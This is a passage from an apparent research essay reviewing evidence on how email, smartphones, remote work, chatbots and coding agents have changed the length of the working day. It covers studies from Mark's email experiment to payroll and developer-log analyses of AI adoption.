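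Without email, the 13 people in the study switched windows about 18 times an hour instead of 37, and they kept a window open for an average of 132 seconds instead of 76. All of them switched less often, and nearly all said in interviews that they could focus for longer. The researchers concluded that email speeds up the pace of work.

The size of this change is harder to interpret than its direction. Opening a new message counts as a switch, so removing email necessarily lowers the count. Participants also went to see colleagues more often, and their average work trip out of the office grew from about 7 minutes to 20. A document left open while a participant is away raises the average window time unless the software detects the absence.

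Participants also wore heart-rate monitors, because a heart rate that varies less usually indicates more stress. Only seven people produced usable data for both periods. Without email, heart rate varied clearly more for five of them, about the same for one and less for one. If email had no effect, chance would produce an average difference this large about one time in fifteen. The researchers call this a strong trend. Walking is a plausible explanation, because trips were longer without email and alternating between sitting and walking makes the heart rate vary more. The researchers think this explanation is unlikely, since people walked in both periods. Participants gave much the same answers to a standard workload questionnaire with and without email.

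The experience of one participant, a laboratory scientist, bears more directly on hours. His superiors used to email him "taskers", urgent jobs that interrupted his experiments. When his email stopped, so did the taskers. His superiors could have phoned or walked down the hall but didn't, and he concluded that the jobs had been unimportant or that they had found the information themselves. This is only one case, but it shows how email can create tasks by making it so easy to ask that people request things they would otherwise do without.

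Some of the work may have moved to other people. Mark and colleagues also surveyed 36 of the participants' teammates every day. The teammates' productivity and stress did not change significantly. They were somewhat less likely to say they could get the information they needed, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

### Checking three times a day

A larger experiment limited email instead of removing it. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one working week, with alerts off and the mailbox closed in between. In another week, they checked as often as they could, with alerts on. Kushlev and Dunn randomized the order of the weeks, whereas participants in the five-day experiment always began with normal use.

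Participants reported checking email about 4.7 times a day in the limited week and 12.5 times in the other. They also reported less distraction and slightly less stress in the limited week, with average daily stress falling from 1.55 to 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. Kushlev and Dunn give the effect as 0.37 standard deviations, which sounds larger than a change of 0.09 points, presumably because it compares each person with themselves rather than with other people. Sleep quality and perceived productivity did not change significantly.

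The study probably overstates the benefit for most office workers, because participants were told to check email constantly during the comparison week, instead of as they normally would, and because it recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email. About two thirds were students, and everyone had some freedom over when to check. A sales representative whose clients expect an answer within the hour might find three checks a day more stressful than thirty.

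The two experiments make it fairly likely that constant email raises stress and fragments work. Neither measured total working hours, and they were too short to show whether colleagues would eventually adjust by sending fewer messages or finding another way to interrupt.

One reason to expect adjustment is that emails produce more emails. Suppose each message leads, on average, to $m$ further ones. A single message then leads to a total of

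$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

messages, as long as $m$ is below one. With $m = 0.5$, the total is two, and with $m = 0.8$ it is five. Faster answers can raise $m$, because a conversation that would have ended with the working day continues in the evening. In the Copilot experiment, by contrast, people got through their email faster without replying to more of it, so the loop is not inevitable.

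### Smartphones and the autonomy paradox

Smartphones let people use email outside the office. In *The Autonomy Paradox*, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013) studied professionals who used mobile email devices such as the BlackBerry. The professionals valued being able to choose when and where to work, but as a group they ended up less free to stop working.

A lawyer with a smartphone can leave the office at five, have dinner with her children and answer a client at nine. She would otherwise have spent the evening at her desk. But the client learns that she answers at nine, and next time sends a question at eight. A colleague who waits until morning now looks slow, so he starts checking in the evening too. As more people answer at night, sending messages then becomes more worthwhile, and after a few months nobody on the team feels able to leave the phone in another room. Each of them decided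 freely, and most still see their phone use as a sign of their autonomy.

Colleagues who answer work messages in the evening can't easily go back, because each is better off answering whatever the other does. Suppose an evening on call lowers a person's well-being by 2 points. If only one of two colleagues answers, that person also gains 3 points in reputation and ends up with 3 − 2 = 1, while the other loses 3 and ends up with −3. If both answer, their reputations are equal and each has −2. If neither answers, both have 0. Both therefore answer and end up with −2, although they could have had 0. Young lawyers in the rat race are caught in the same trap, but theirs starts with ambition rather than convenience.

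If the autonomy paradox account is right, a team should be able to protect time off by agreeing on a rule, even if its members can't do so alone. Perlow and Porter (2009), in *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required*, tried such rules at the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants on one team had to take a full day off in the middle of the week, and those on other teams had to take one evening a week without work or messages. They resisted at first, but later reported more satisfaction with their jobs and work-life balance than colleagues on ordinary teams. This fits the autonomy paradox, but the teams also talked more openly about how they worked, which may itself have raised satisfaction.

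Expecting staff to monitor email outside working hours can harm them even when few messages arrive. *Killing Me Softly* describes this expectation as a source of stress because employees have to divide their attention between work and home. The resulting anxiety affects their health and relationships, and those of their partners. A record of working hours would miss almost all of this harm, because an evening on call may contain three minutes of work.

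### Did phones add hours?

Good evidence that phones lengthened total working hours is surprisingly hard to find. Perlow and Porter reported that most of the roughly 1,000 professionals they surveyed spent 20 to 25 hours a week monitoring their BlackBerrys outside the office, on top of working weeks that usually exceeded 50 hours. Counting all of that monitoring as work would usually bring the total above 70 hours, but people can monitor a phone while cooking or watching television, and the figure doesn't separate reading messages from having the phone within reach.

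Recent activity logs show how common evening work has become. Microsoft (2025), in *Breaking down the infinite workday*, found that 29% of active workers were back in their inboxes by ten at night, and that the average employee sent or received more than 50 messages outside core hours. Both are measures of after-hours work and don't show whether total hours rose. A message received at eight in the evening also counts whether or not anyone reads it. (Microsoft recommends AI agents as part of the solution, and sells them.)

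The long-run data suggest that email and smartphones did not greatly lengthen hours for workers in general. By Friedman's figures, the average American working week was as long in 2012 as in 1980, though email spread through offices in between. Other trends could have offset an increase, and surveys probably miss two-minute checks of email. An average that includes waiters and factory workers could also hide longer hours for professionals. Still, if email and phones had added even three hours a week for everyone, other changes would have had to cut three hours.

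### What carries over to agents

Agents share the washing machine's main weakness: they make it easy to do more and to do it better. People came to expect clean shirts once everyone had a washer, and they may come to expect polished dashboards once everyone has an agent to build them. Work also moves to whoever has the tool. Some JetBrains staff kept tasks they would once have handed to a colleague, much as families took their washing back from the laundress.

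How much the work expands depends on the task. A family has only so many shirts to wash, however high its standards of cleanliness. An insurance clerk likewise has only so many claims to process, unless faster processing encourages customers to file more, but software has no such limit. In some jobs, agents could also prevent work, as vaccines prevent illness. An agent that fixes the cause of a recurring fault removes all the later repairs, whereas one that only speeds up each repair does not.

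Email multiplies the requests you get from other people, while an agent mainly multiplies the work you can start yourself. But agents can also write email, so sending a request takes even less effort than it did for the laboratory scientist's superiors, who had to type their taskers. If both sides use agents, $m$ could approach one and conversations could become very long. This takes little of people's time while the agents read each other's messages, but a lot once a person has to read the whole exchange to approve the outcome.

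An agent can also answer messages, which neither the BlackBerry nor the washing machine could do. Suppose an agent handles a share $s$ of incoming messages by itself, and faster answers make the total number grow by a factor $g$. The number that still needs a person changes by the factor

$$g\,(1-s).$$

If a person receives 50 messages a day and an AI agent handles 80% of them, ten remain. The volume would have to grow fivefold before the person was handling 50 again. But the remaining ten are probably the hardest. If each takes twice as long as the average message used to, the volume only has to grow two and a half times to cancel out the time saved.

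Such an agent could ease the autonomy paradox by answering a client who writes at nine while the lawyer is at dinner. But it could also worsen the paradox if the client gets used to replies within a minute at any hour. When the agent needs the lawyer's approval, waiting until morning would then seem slower than ever. The outcome probably depends on how often the agent has to ask for approval and whether the client knows who is answering.

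The paradox explains less about people who work alone, because it depends on someone else noticing when they reply. If an engineer drops a private side project on Saturday morning, no client is left waiting and no colleague looks better by comparison, so he is freer to stop than the lawyer was. Some engineers spend their weekends working anyway, and their projects may be more like laundry that is never quite finished than a phone that keeps ringing.

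## What remote work did to the length of the day

Working from home saves people the time they spent commuting, but it also removes the trip home, which ended the working day for most office staff. Agents similarly save time and remove some of the points at which people used to stop. The effects of remote work are much better measured than those of email or smartphones, because millions of people switched within weeks in early 2020, when software was already logging what they did. The first results suggested that working days had become longer, but later results are mixed, and several show shorter days.

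### Forty-eight minutes

DeFilippis and co-authors used email and meeting records from more than three million people in 16 large cities in North America, Europe and the Middle East. They compared the eight weeks before and after each city's lockdown began. The workday lasted 48.5 minutes longer after lockdown, which is their best-known result (Fortune, 2020). People also had about 13% more meetings and sent 1.4 more emails a day to colleagues, but the meetings were shorter, and total time in meetings fell by almost 19 minutes a day. The workday returned to its old length during the study in a few cities, such as Los Angeles and Chicago, but was still longer well into May in New York, San Jose and most of Europe.

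The 48.5-minute increase is in workday span, the time from a person's first email or meeting to the last. Sending more emails and having more meetings can lengthen this span even if people keep the same hours, but that effect is small here. Before lockdown, people sent about 27 emails a day to colleagues and had about six meetings. Adding 1.4 emails and 0.8 meetings at random times would lengthen the recorded day by only about two minutes, so people did start earlier or finish later. The records don't show what they did in between, and a parent who spent the afternoon teaching a child may have made up the time after the child's bedtime.

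*Where Did the Commute Time Go?* (Kun, Sadun and colleagues, 2020) uses diaries from about 1,300 American knowledge workers. Between August 2019 and the summer of 2020, the average workday grew by 36 minutes from start to finish, but total working time did not increase. Commuting fell by 41 minutes a day, and personal activities rose by 37.

These averages combine very different results for managers and other staff. Managers' span grew by 56 minutes, and they gained only 23 minutes of personal time. Employees who managed nobody gained more than an hour of personal time, and their span did not change. Different people filled in the diaries each time, and they described the day they thought most representative of their week, which may leave out occasional late days. Despite these weaknesses, the diaries are the most direct evidence that a longer span needn't mean longer hours.

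### More hours for the same output

Working hours rose at HCL Technologies, an Indian IT services company, after it sent everyone home in March 2020. Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2023) studied more than 10,000 of its skilled staff in *Work from Home and Productivity*. Software on company laptops recorded time only when people were actively using a work program or had a meeting in the calendar, so eight hours at a desk might count as five. Each employee also had a monthly target, such as a number of pieces of code that met the client's standards, and the company recorded how much of it they completed.

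After the switch to remote work, recorded time rose by about 1.6 hours per working day, adjusted for the earlier trend. Output fell by about half a percentage point of the target, and output per hour fell by between 8% and 19%, depending on the measure. In the hours identity, the number of tasks stayed the same and the human time per task rose, whereas agents are supposed to reduce it.

Gibbs and colleagues mainly blame meetings and coordination. For 914 of the employees, they also had data from Microsoft's workplace software. Each week, these people spent 0.7 hours more in meetings and calls and lost 1.4 hours of focus time, meaning stretches of at least two hours without interruptions. Focus time fell by more than meeting time rose because meetings were shorter but more frequent, and three half-hour calls may leave an afternoon without a two-hour gap. Working hours rose by 6.0 a week among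 people who had dealt with many colleagues before the switch and by 3.5 among the others, as one would expect if coordination was the problem. Targets stayed the same, so people apparently kept working until they met them.

One log shows an increase of 1.6 hours a day, or eight hours a week, while the Microsoft log, which also counts short breaks as work, shows only 2.7 hours a week, 1.8 of them outside regular hours. Some of the difference may come from conversations that went unrecorded in the office and became recorded calls at home, though the economists think this explains little. People may also have taken fewer breaks, which would make work more intense without making the day longer. But the time between the start and end of the recorded workday grew by an hour and a half, which supports the larger figure.

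Whether these employees gained or lost free time depends on which log is right. Their round-trip commute had averaged about 78 minutes a day. According to the first log, they spent all of that time working, plus another 18 minutes. According to the second, they gained about 45 minutes of free time a day.

The HCL study had no control group, so the pandemic could have caused some of the increase in hours. But Gibbs and colleagues note that hours jumped as soon as people went home and then did not follow infection rates. Employees with longer commutes did not add more hours than others, so time saved on commuting doesn't explain the increase. Parents added about 0.3 hours a day more than employees without children, who still added 1.4.

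The economists also considered whether people worked longer because restaurants and cinemas had closed. They rejected this explanation because longer hours would then have raised output. That argument is weaker than it looks, since people who stop when they meet a fixed target can also spread the same work over an empty evening. Better evidence against the explanation is that hours dipped only slightly and temporarily each time India eased its restrictions.

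### Where the commuting time went

Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2023), in *Time Savings when Working from Home*, surveyed full-time workers in 27 countries in mid-2021 and early 2022. They asked those who had worked mainly from home at some point during the pandemic what they did with the time they no longer spent commuting. A day working from home saved an average of 72 minutes.

| Use of the time saved | Share | Minutes per day at home |
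|---|---|---|
| Main job or a second job | 40% | 29 |
| Leisure and exercise | 34% | 24 |
| Caring for children or relatives | 11% | 8 |
| Chores, home improvement and shopping | about 15% | 11 |

On these figures, people worked about half an hour longer and still had 43 more minutes for everything else. Remote work therefore lengthened the day if only working hours are counted, but shortened it if travel is included.

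How people divided the saved time varied a good deal between countries. Workers in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan gave 53% of it to their jobs, and workers in Germany gave 31%. The share didn't depend only on how much time people saved, since a day at home in Japan saved 100 minutes and only 32% of that went to work. Compared with women who didn't live with children under 14, women who did spent about 11 more minutes of the daily saving on care, and men who did spent about 9 more.

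Respondents had to divide the saved time into percentages that added up to 100, so they could not report an increase in working time longer than their commute. Staff at HCL seem to have had such an increase, judging by the first log there. The answers are also estimates from memory, about a time when people in some countries had little else to do. The 40% is therefore a rough figure for the early years, and it excludes extra hours that had other causes.

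### Two days a week at Trip.com

The best experimental evidence comes from Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company. In August and September 2021, it randomly assigned 1,612 engineers, marketing staff and finance staff to two groups by birthday. Those born on odd days of the month could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays for six months, while those born on even days had to come in all week. In *How Hybrid Working From Home Works Out*, Bloom, Han and Liang (2022) measured hours using building records, which showed time in the office, and records from the company's virtual private network (VPN), which showed when staff were connected. Staff need the VPN to reach the company's servers from home.

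People with the option to work from home spent 6.4 fewer hours in the office and 3.4 more hours on the VPN over Wednesday and Friday combined. In a survey, 107 employees said they were connected for about 75% of the time they worked at home, so 3.4 hours on the VPN meant about 4.5 hours of work. They therefore worked about 1.9 hours less on those two days. They made up about a quarter of an hour over the other five days, so their week was a little over an hour and a half shorter.

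That estimate depends heavily on the 75%. If people were connected for only 53% of their time at home, they worked as long as before. They also took fewer days off, because they could work through a mild illness or while waiting for a delivery. This added about three working days a year, or half an hour a week, which reduces the saving further unless the daily averages already include it.

More work moved to evenings and weekends, as both VPN use and messages outside core hours increased. People went to the dentist or collected their children during the day and caught up later. Even so, total hours probably fell, so a colleague who sends messages at nine at night may be working less than before.

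*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), by the same researchers, reports that the hybrid option cut the quit rate by a third and made no difference to performance reviews over two years. One of the researchers, Liang, is a co-founder and the chairman of Trip.com, but the company had good reason to want an honest answer because it had worried that staff would slack off at home.

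Employees do not always think they work less from home. Sixth Tone's *Over 70% of Trip.com Staff Choose Working From Home* cites later company data in which about half of remote employees believed their week had grown by 30 minutes to two hours. Conditions may have changed since the trial, or the VPN estimate may be wrong. An hour of work after dinner may also be easier to remember than an hour off on a Wednesday afternoon.

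In an earlier trial at the same company, by contrast, call-centre staff who worked at home put in more hours than colleagues in the office, partly because they took fewer breaks. They also got more done per minute. The results may differ because call-centre staff have to answer calls throughout a shift, while engineers work on projects and have more choice about when to do them.

### What the diaries show now

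Remote work has since become established. In 2025, 35% of employed Americans did at least some of their work at home on days they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The share was 24% in 2019 and 34% in 2022, according to Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026).

*The Allocation of Time and Remote Work* (Makridis, 2023) compares occupations by how easily people can do them from home, which reduces selection bias. The paper has since been updated with diaries up to 2024. Makridis reports in *Fortune* (2025) that between 2019 and 2024, time worked on Fridays fell by about 90 minutes in jobs that people can do from home, after adjusting for age, education and occupation. It fell much less in other jobs. Before adjustment, the Friday average in the most remote-friendly jobs fell from 8 hours 24 minutes to 7 hours 6 minutes.

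Some of those 78 minutes may have moved to other days. Makridis estimates that work on the average weekday fell by about 13 minutes, or 65 minutes over five days. If both figures describe the same workers, work from Monday to Thursday rose by about 13 minutes in total. This fits what Makridis says in Korn Ferry's *The Growing 'Friday Effect'*, that the Friday hours went mainly to leisure while some people worked longer on other weekdays. Diaries miss short email checks, so the true decline may be smaller. Chatbots spread at the end of this period and could account for a little of the decline.

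In *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time*, Pabilonia and Vernon (2025) use the same survey but compare people by where they work. Remote work now makes up 20.6% of all American working hours. In 2017–18, women who worked remotely spent 1.2 hours a day less on work and commuting than women who worked on site. By 2023–24 the gap had closed, because remote women spent 0.8 hours more than before and on-site women spent 0.4 hours less. Men with hybrid schedules spent an hour a day less on work and commuting than men with such schedules had before the pandemic, partly because they commuted less.

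The increase among remote women may reflect a change in who worked remotely. Before the pandemic, few people did, and many of them may have chosen it because they wanted shorter hours. Once ordinary full-time staff joined them, the group's average hours would have risen even if each woman worked as long as before.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. The email records show that the span of the workday grew in the spring of 2020, and the diaries from that summer show that it could grow without people working more hours. But this doesn't explain the results at HCL, where active time also rose.

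HCL and Trip.com differed in many other ways. HCL moved everyone to full-time remote work within days, while schools were closed. Trip.com let staff work from home two days a week, in a city with very few infections, and they did so on fewer than half of the eligible days. Anyone with a noisy flat could stay in the office. Teams tended to choose the same days at home, so they could meet in person on the others, which HCL's staff could not do. *What are the optimal hybrid work-from-home days* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) registers a trial at Qunar, another Chinese travel company, that assigns teams to between zero and three days at home. The trial could show whether the problems begin at a certain number of days.

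Coordination is probably the most important difference. In the American diaries, the span of the workday grew for managers but not for other employees, and at HCL hours rose most among people with many internal contacts. Both groups depend on others to get their work done, and remote work made talking to others harder. Companies can learn to reduce this problem, for example by holding fewer meetings.

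Monitoring may also have played a part. HCL had used its monitoring software long before the pandemic, so the software alone can't explain a sudden increase, but recorded hours may have mattered more once managers could no longer see who was at their desk. Supervisors gave better ratings to staff with more recorded hours, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale for each extra hour a day, while completing more of the target made no clear difference. This gives staff a reason to stay active on their laptops even after a slow afternoon, and AI-enabled monitoring could strengthen that incentive.

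### Reading the first year of agents

By May 2024, Americans in jobs suited to remote work were working slightly shorter weekdays than before the pandemic, although the evidence four years earlier had suggested that remote work added most of an hour to the day. Most evidence on agents comes from a similarly early stage. The Berkeley researchers watched a company for eight months, and JetBrains supplied five weeks of usage records. Many of the problems they describe, such as colleagues sending unchecked AI-written code for review, are coordination problems that a team might solve in its second year.

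The early evidence could also be too optimistic. HCL kept its targets the same when output per hour fell, so staff worked longer hours to meet them. If a company keeps its targets the same while agents raise output per hour, staff gain free time, as the Korean office workers seem to have done, but only until the company sets new targets. Employers also had no claim on the time workers used to spend commuting, yet workers gave them about 40% of it. Agents save time during paid hours, and employers are more likely to want that time back.

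Work with agents may never settle the way remote work did by about 2022. Working from home changed little between 2021 and 2025, so people had time to find out which meetings they could drop and which evenings to keep free. A team that has just learned to review the work of one generation of agents may have to start again when the next generation produces three times as much.

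## Hours measured since generative AI and agents arrived

Several large studies have measured working time since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and their results differ in both direction and size. American time diaries suggest that people in jobs suited to AI soon worked almost four hours a week longer, while Danish payroll records show no change. Both findings concern chatbots; the evidence on agents comes mainly from logs of software developers' activity, in which output doubled while the working day changed only a little.

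### Jobs that AI could help with

The American Time Use Survey records how people spend a day, but it doesn't ask whether they use AI. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, therefore compared occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could help with or take over. For ChatGPT they used scores from an earlier study, in which a language model had judged which of an occupation's tasks people could do better with ChatGPT. They ranked occupations by this score from 1 to 100 and checked whether hours rose more in the higher-ranked ones between 2022 and 2023. In simplified form, they estimated

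$$H = \beta\,(E \times P) + \text{controls} + \text{error},$$

where $H$ is weekly working hours, $E$ is the occupation's rank, and $P$ is 1 in 2023 and 0 in 2022. The controls include age, education, state, industry and the occupation itself, so it doesn't matter that managers have always worked longer than barbers.

Weekly working hours rose by an estimated 0.075 hours more for each additional percentile rank of exposure ($\beta$ = 0.075). The 75th percentile is 50 ranks above the 25th, so hours rose by 50 × 0.075 = 3.75 more a week at the 75th percentile than at the 25th. Leisure fell by about as much. Respondents worked 35.2 hours a week on average, so the difference in working hours is almost 11% of the average week.

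The increase appeared only in occupations where people usually worked less than 45 hours a week. The main analysis also leaves out the technology sector, so it covers few of the programmers and founders who describe coding until two in the morning.

For a longer view, Jiang and colleagues measured exposure in every year from 2004 to 2023. They took the most cited 1% of AI patents, about 9,000 in all, and had an OpenAI model rate from 1 to 10 how closely each patent matched the tasks of each occupation. With $s_{oi}$ for the rating of patent $i$ for occupation $o$, exposure in year $t$ is the sum over the patents of the latest five years,

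$$E_{ot} = \sum_{i} s_{oi},$$

which they again turned into a ranking. Computer managers and management analysts come out near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers at the bottom. On this measure, people at the 75th percentile work 2.25 hours a week more than people at the 25th. But management analysts probably worked longer than dancers before anyone filed these patents. When the researchers compare each occupation only with itself as its rank rises or falls, the difference shrinks to 1.15 hours.

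The researchers also use the term "AI" broadly. The influential patents they list include Apple's touch gestures and a communication system for doorbells. Their twenty-year analysis is closer to a study of digital technology in general, and it provides little evidence about chatbots and none about agents.

### Productivity, monitoring and bargaining power

Jiang and colleagues tested three explanations for the longer hours, which correspond to parts of the incentive model. AI might make workers' effort more productive, make that effort easier to monitor, or leave workers with too little of the gain to take more free time.

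To test productivity, they used the OpenAI model to classify each pair of patent and occupation by whether the patent helps the people in that occupation or replaces them. It classified 77% of the pairs as helping and 19% as replacing. Ranking occupations by how far the help outweighs the replacement gives a difference of 2.8 hours a week, compared with 2.25 for exposure in general. Hourly pay is also higher in occupations that AI helps more. Both results fit the idea that people work longer when an hour of their work produces more.

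To test the effect of monitoring, the researchers compared working hours before and after the pandemic began in 65 occupations that people can do from home. Hours rose more in occupations where AI surveillance tools are more useful, with a difference of 2.2 hours a week between occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of usefulness. The researchers found no such difference among the self-employed, who have no employer to monitor them. This is a sensible check, but self-employed people also have fewer colleagues to coordinate with. At HCL, the Indian IT company, meetings and coordination were the main reason hours rose when everyone switched to working from home. If jobs suited to surveillance also involve many meetings, the test would give the same result even if monitoring had no effect.

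The evidence on bargaining power is more convincing. Where employers had many vacancies for each employee, so workers could leave more easily, the increase in hours was 2.9 hours smaller, a difference about as large as the average effect. A second measure, based on how many employers compete for the same staff, gave a difference of only 0.75 hours and was less certain statistically. The increase was also smaller in industries where companies have the power to raise prices, by 0.6 or 1.55 hours depending on the measure, though only the larger figure is statistically significant. Companies with such power have more profit to share with their staff, so this also fits the idea that employers and competition set the hours.

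Layoffs might also lengthen hours, if the remaining staff took over the work of those who left. This is unlikely for the period Jiang and colleagues studied, because they found no clear link between AI exposure and employment up to 2023.

### Could ChatGPT have added four hours in a year?

Exposure is not the same as use. A management analyst who has never opened ChatGPT counts as highly exposed. To get from exposed occupations to actual users, one can divide by the difference in use, as economists did with the offer of Copilot. Fewer than three in ten American workers used generative AI for work in a given week in 2024. Suppose, generously, that the share of users was 40 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th. Each user would then have to work

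$$\frac{3.75}{0.40} \approx 9.4$$

hours a week longer. But the St. Louis Fed estimates that weekly users had help from AI in at most 24.9% of their working hours, or about ten hours in a 40-hour week. Almost every hour in which they used AI at all would have had to be an additional hour of work. A smaller difference in use makes the result even less plausible, and use was probably lower in 2023, the year the diaries cover.

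The calculation assumes that ChatGPT affected only its users. Colleagues who didn't use it may also have worked longer if managers began to expect more from everyone, but this seems unlikely to have added so many hours within a year.

Some other change in the same occupations therefore probably contributed. The pandemic is an obvious candidate, since the most exposed occupations are mostly desk jobs, many of which people can do from home. Using the same survey, Makridis found that people in remote-friendly jobs worked less in 2024 than in 2019. If their working time was lowest in 2022 and partly recovered in 2023 as companies called staff back to the office, the recovery would look like an effect of ChatGPT in a comparison of those two years.

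Jiang and colleagues tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect in two other ways. The increase was larger in states where more people had searched Google for ChatGPT in its first month, but those states may also have more office workers who were returning to their desks. The increase was also about twice as large in the occupations that generative AI helps most, but that difference was not statistically significant. Neither check establishes that ChatGPT caused the increase. With only one year of diaries after ChatGPT, the study also can't show whether the increase lasted. Diaries for 2024 and 2025 are now available, so it would be easy to repeat the comparison with them.

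The direction could still be right. An increase of half an hour a week would be plausible, but diaries that cover one day per person are too noisy to detect it reliably over a single year.

### Hours on the payroll

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in late 2023 and late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of each person's monthly pay and hours. The surveys identified who uses chatbots, so the study did not have to infer use from exposure. In the second survey, 25,000 workers responded from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations, including software developers, lawyers, teachers and office clerks. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare how hours changed for users and similar non-users up to December 2024.

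Recorded hours did not change. The estimates are close to zero and precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction, or about 44 minutes a week for someone working Denmark's usual full-time week of 37 hours. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains, and no occupation showed a significant effect.

Hours were also similar in workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. Comparing workplaces helps because chatbots might lengthen everyone's hours by raising managers' expectations. Users and non-users in the same office would then both work longer, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the increase.

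In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. But 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking the quality of AI output or writing rules for its use. About 17% of users in workplaces that encouraged chatbots had taken on such new tasks, compared with 8% elsewhere. If the answers are right, most of the time saved went back into work, and the time rebound was close to 100% for many users.

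For salaried staff, however, payroll records often show only contract hours. The Danish result could therefore miss both unpaid evening work and the kind of leisure that Korean office workers reported taking at their desks. It mainly rules out changes that an employer would have to record on the payroll, such as paid overtime or a move to part-time work. If chatbots had freed enough time for people to negotiate a shorter week, the records should have shown some sign of it by the end of 2024.

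Whether the result applies to other countries is less clear. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Denmark is a good place to look for early effects, because companies can hire and fire almost as easily as in the United States and Danish workers took up chatbots about as quickly as Americans. Most workers in the occupations they studied also negotiate with their employer every year. But strong unions and a 37-hour norm make it harder for Danish employers to ask for 42 hours. If Jiang and colleagues are right that hours rise most where workers have little bargaining power, Denmark is one of the last places to expect an increase.

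### Twice the pull requests in almost the same number of days

The Danish records and the diaries end before agents spread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* measures working time at a mid-sized software company whose developers moved to agents. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Developers had unlimited use of Cursor, an AI code editor, and later of Claude Code. The researchers analysed records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

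The company reached its target in the tenth month. The table compares the average developer in early 2025 with April 2026.

| Monthly average per developer | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 21 | 43 |
| Commits | 79 | 150 |
| Days with any logged activity | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Weekend days with any logged activity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
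| Time from first to last activity on an active day | 4.7 hours | 5.6 hours |

These raw changes include the effects of anything else that happened at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing adopters with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Adoption lengthened the logged span of the day by 38 minutes, or by 20 minutes after they controlled for changes that affected everyone in a given month.

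To find out how much of the additional output came from additional days, they split monthly pull requests into active days and pull requests per active day. At the level of AI use in April 2026, they estimate that AI raised active days by 13% and pull requests per active day by 59%. The two effects multiply, so their shares add up only in logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 1.13}{\ln 1.13 + \ln 1.59} = \frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.46} \approx 0.21.$$

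Extra days therefore account for about a fifth of the gain, and longer hours on the same days account for part of the rest. The researchers estimate that AI had lengthened the logged span by 1.1 hours at that level of use. Even if developers worked all of that extra time on top of an eight-hour day, and produced at the same rate throughout, the extra days and hours together would explain less than half of the gain.

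The true figure is probably a good deal lower, because additional timestamps make the logged day look longer. With $n$ timestamps at random moments in $L$ hours of work, the expected span is

$$L\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

For a nine-hour day, this calculation gives a span of 4.7 hours with about 3.2 timestamps and 5.6 hours with about 4.3. A third more timestamps would therefore produce the whole increase in the table even if nobody worked longer. Commits per active day actually rose by about three quarters, from 5.6 to 9.9. The calculation is rough because real timestamps cluster, but it suggests that the longer span could be entirely an artefact of having more timestamps.

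The count of active days has the same problem. A month has about 21 working days, and these developers presumably worked on most of the seven that had no logged activity, in meetings or reading code. When people submit twice as much, more of those days appear in the log.

The rise in off-hours activity is harder to attribute to agents alone, because the share outside usual hours would have stayed at 7% if they had doubled activity equally at all hours. Commits by agents might raise that share, but the researchers found the same pattern when they counted only new pull requests and reviews, which agents at this company did not author. Some work seems to have moved into evenings and early mornings, as it did at the company in the Berkeley study. How much time this took is unknown, since a logged event could represent two hours of work or thirty seconds.

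These developers also didn't gain free time. If pull requests doubled while working hours stayed the same, the human time per pull request halved and the time rebound was 100%. One would expect this at a company that asked for twice the output, but the target alone doesn't explain the increase, because output barely changed when the company announced the target. Output rose when each developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more.

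The company also avoided longer hours by reviewing less. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, so reviewing less may have been a good decision. But if unread code causes trouble in a year, repairs will take up some of the hours saved on review.

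A report by Multitudes, a New Zealand firm that sells software for tracking engineering teams, covers several companies. It followed more than 500 developers as their employers introduced AI tools, according to LeadDev's *How engineering leaders can dictate AI success* (2026). The research took 15 months, according to Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?*. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that developers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal schedules.

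A 19.6% rise in after-hours commits adds few commits if they were rare to begin with. If they made up 7% of all commits, as off-hours activity did at the company with the 2× target, the rise would add about 1.4 after-hours commits for every 100 total commits before. After-hours commits also rose less than pull requests did. If total commits grew as fast as pull requests, the share made after hours fell.

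Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, attributes the late commits partly to employers. Interviewees told the researchers they felt "additional pressure to get more work done". The report doesn't prove that AI caused either change. It came out in late 2025, so it mostly reflects weaker tools than the agents developers use now.

### People with long days have more time to use AI

Monitoring software covers many more kinds of office work than code repositories do. ActivTrak, which sells such software to employers, summarised three years of records on 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations in *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (March 2026). The average workday span fell from 8 hours 53 minutes in 2023 to 8 hours 44 minutes in 2025, while the time ActivTrak classifies as productive grew by 19 minutes, to 6 hours 36 minutes. Time spent collaborating rose by a third, and the average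 stretch of focused work shrank from about 14 minutes to 13.

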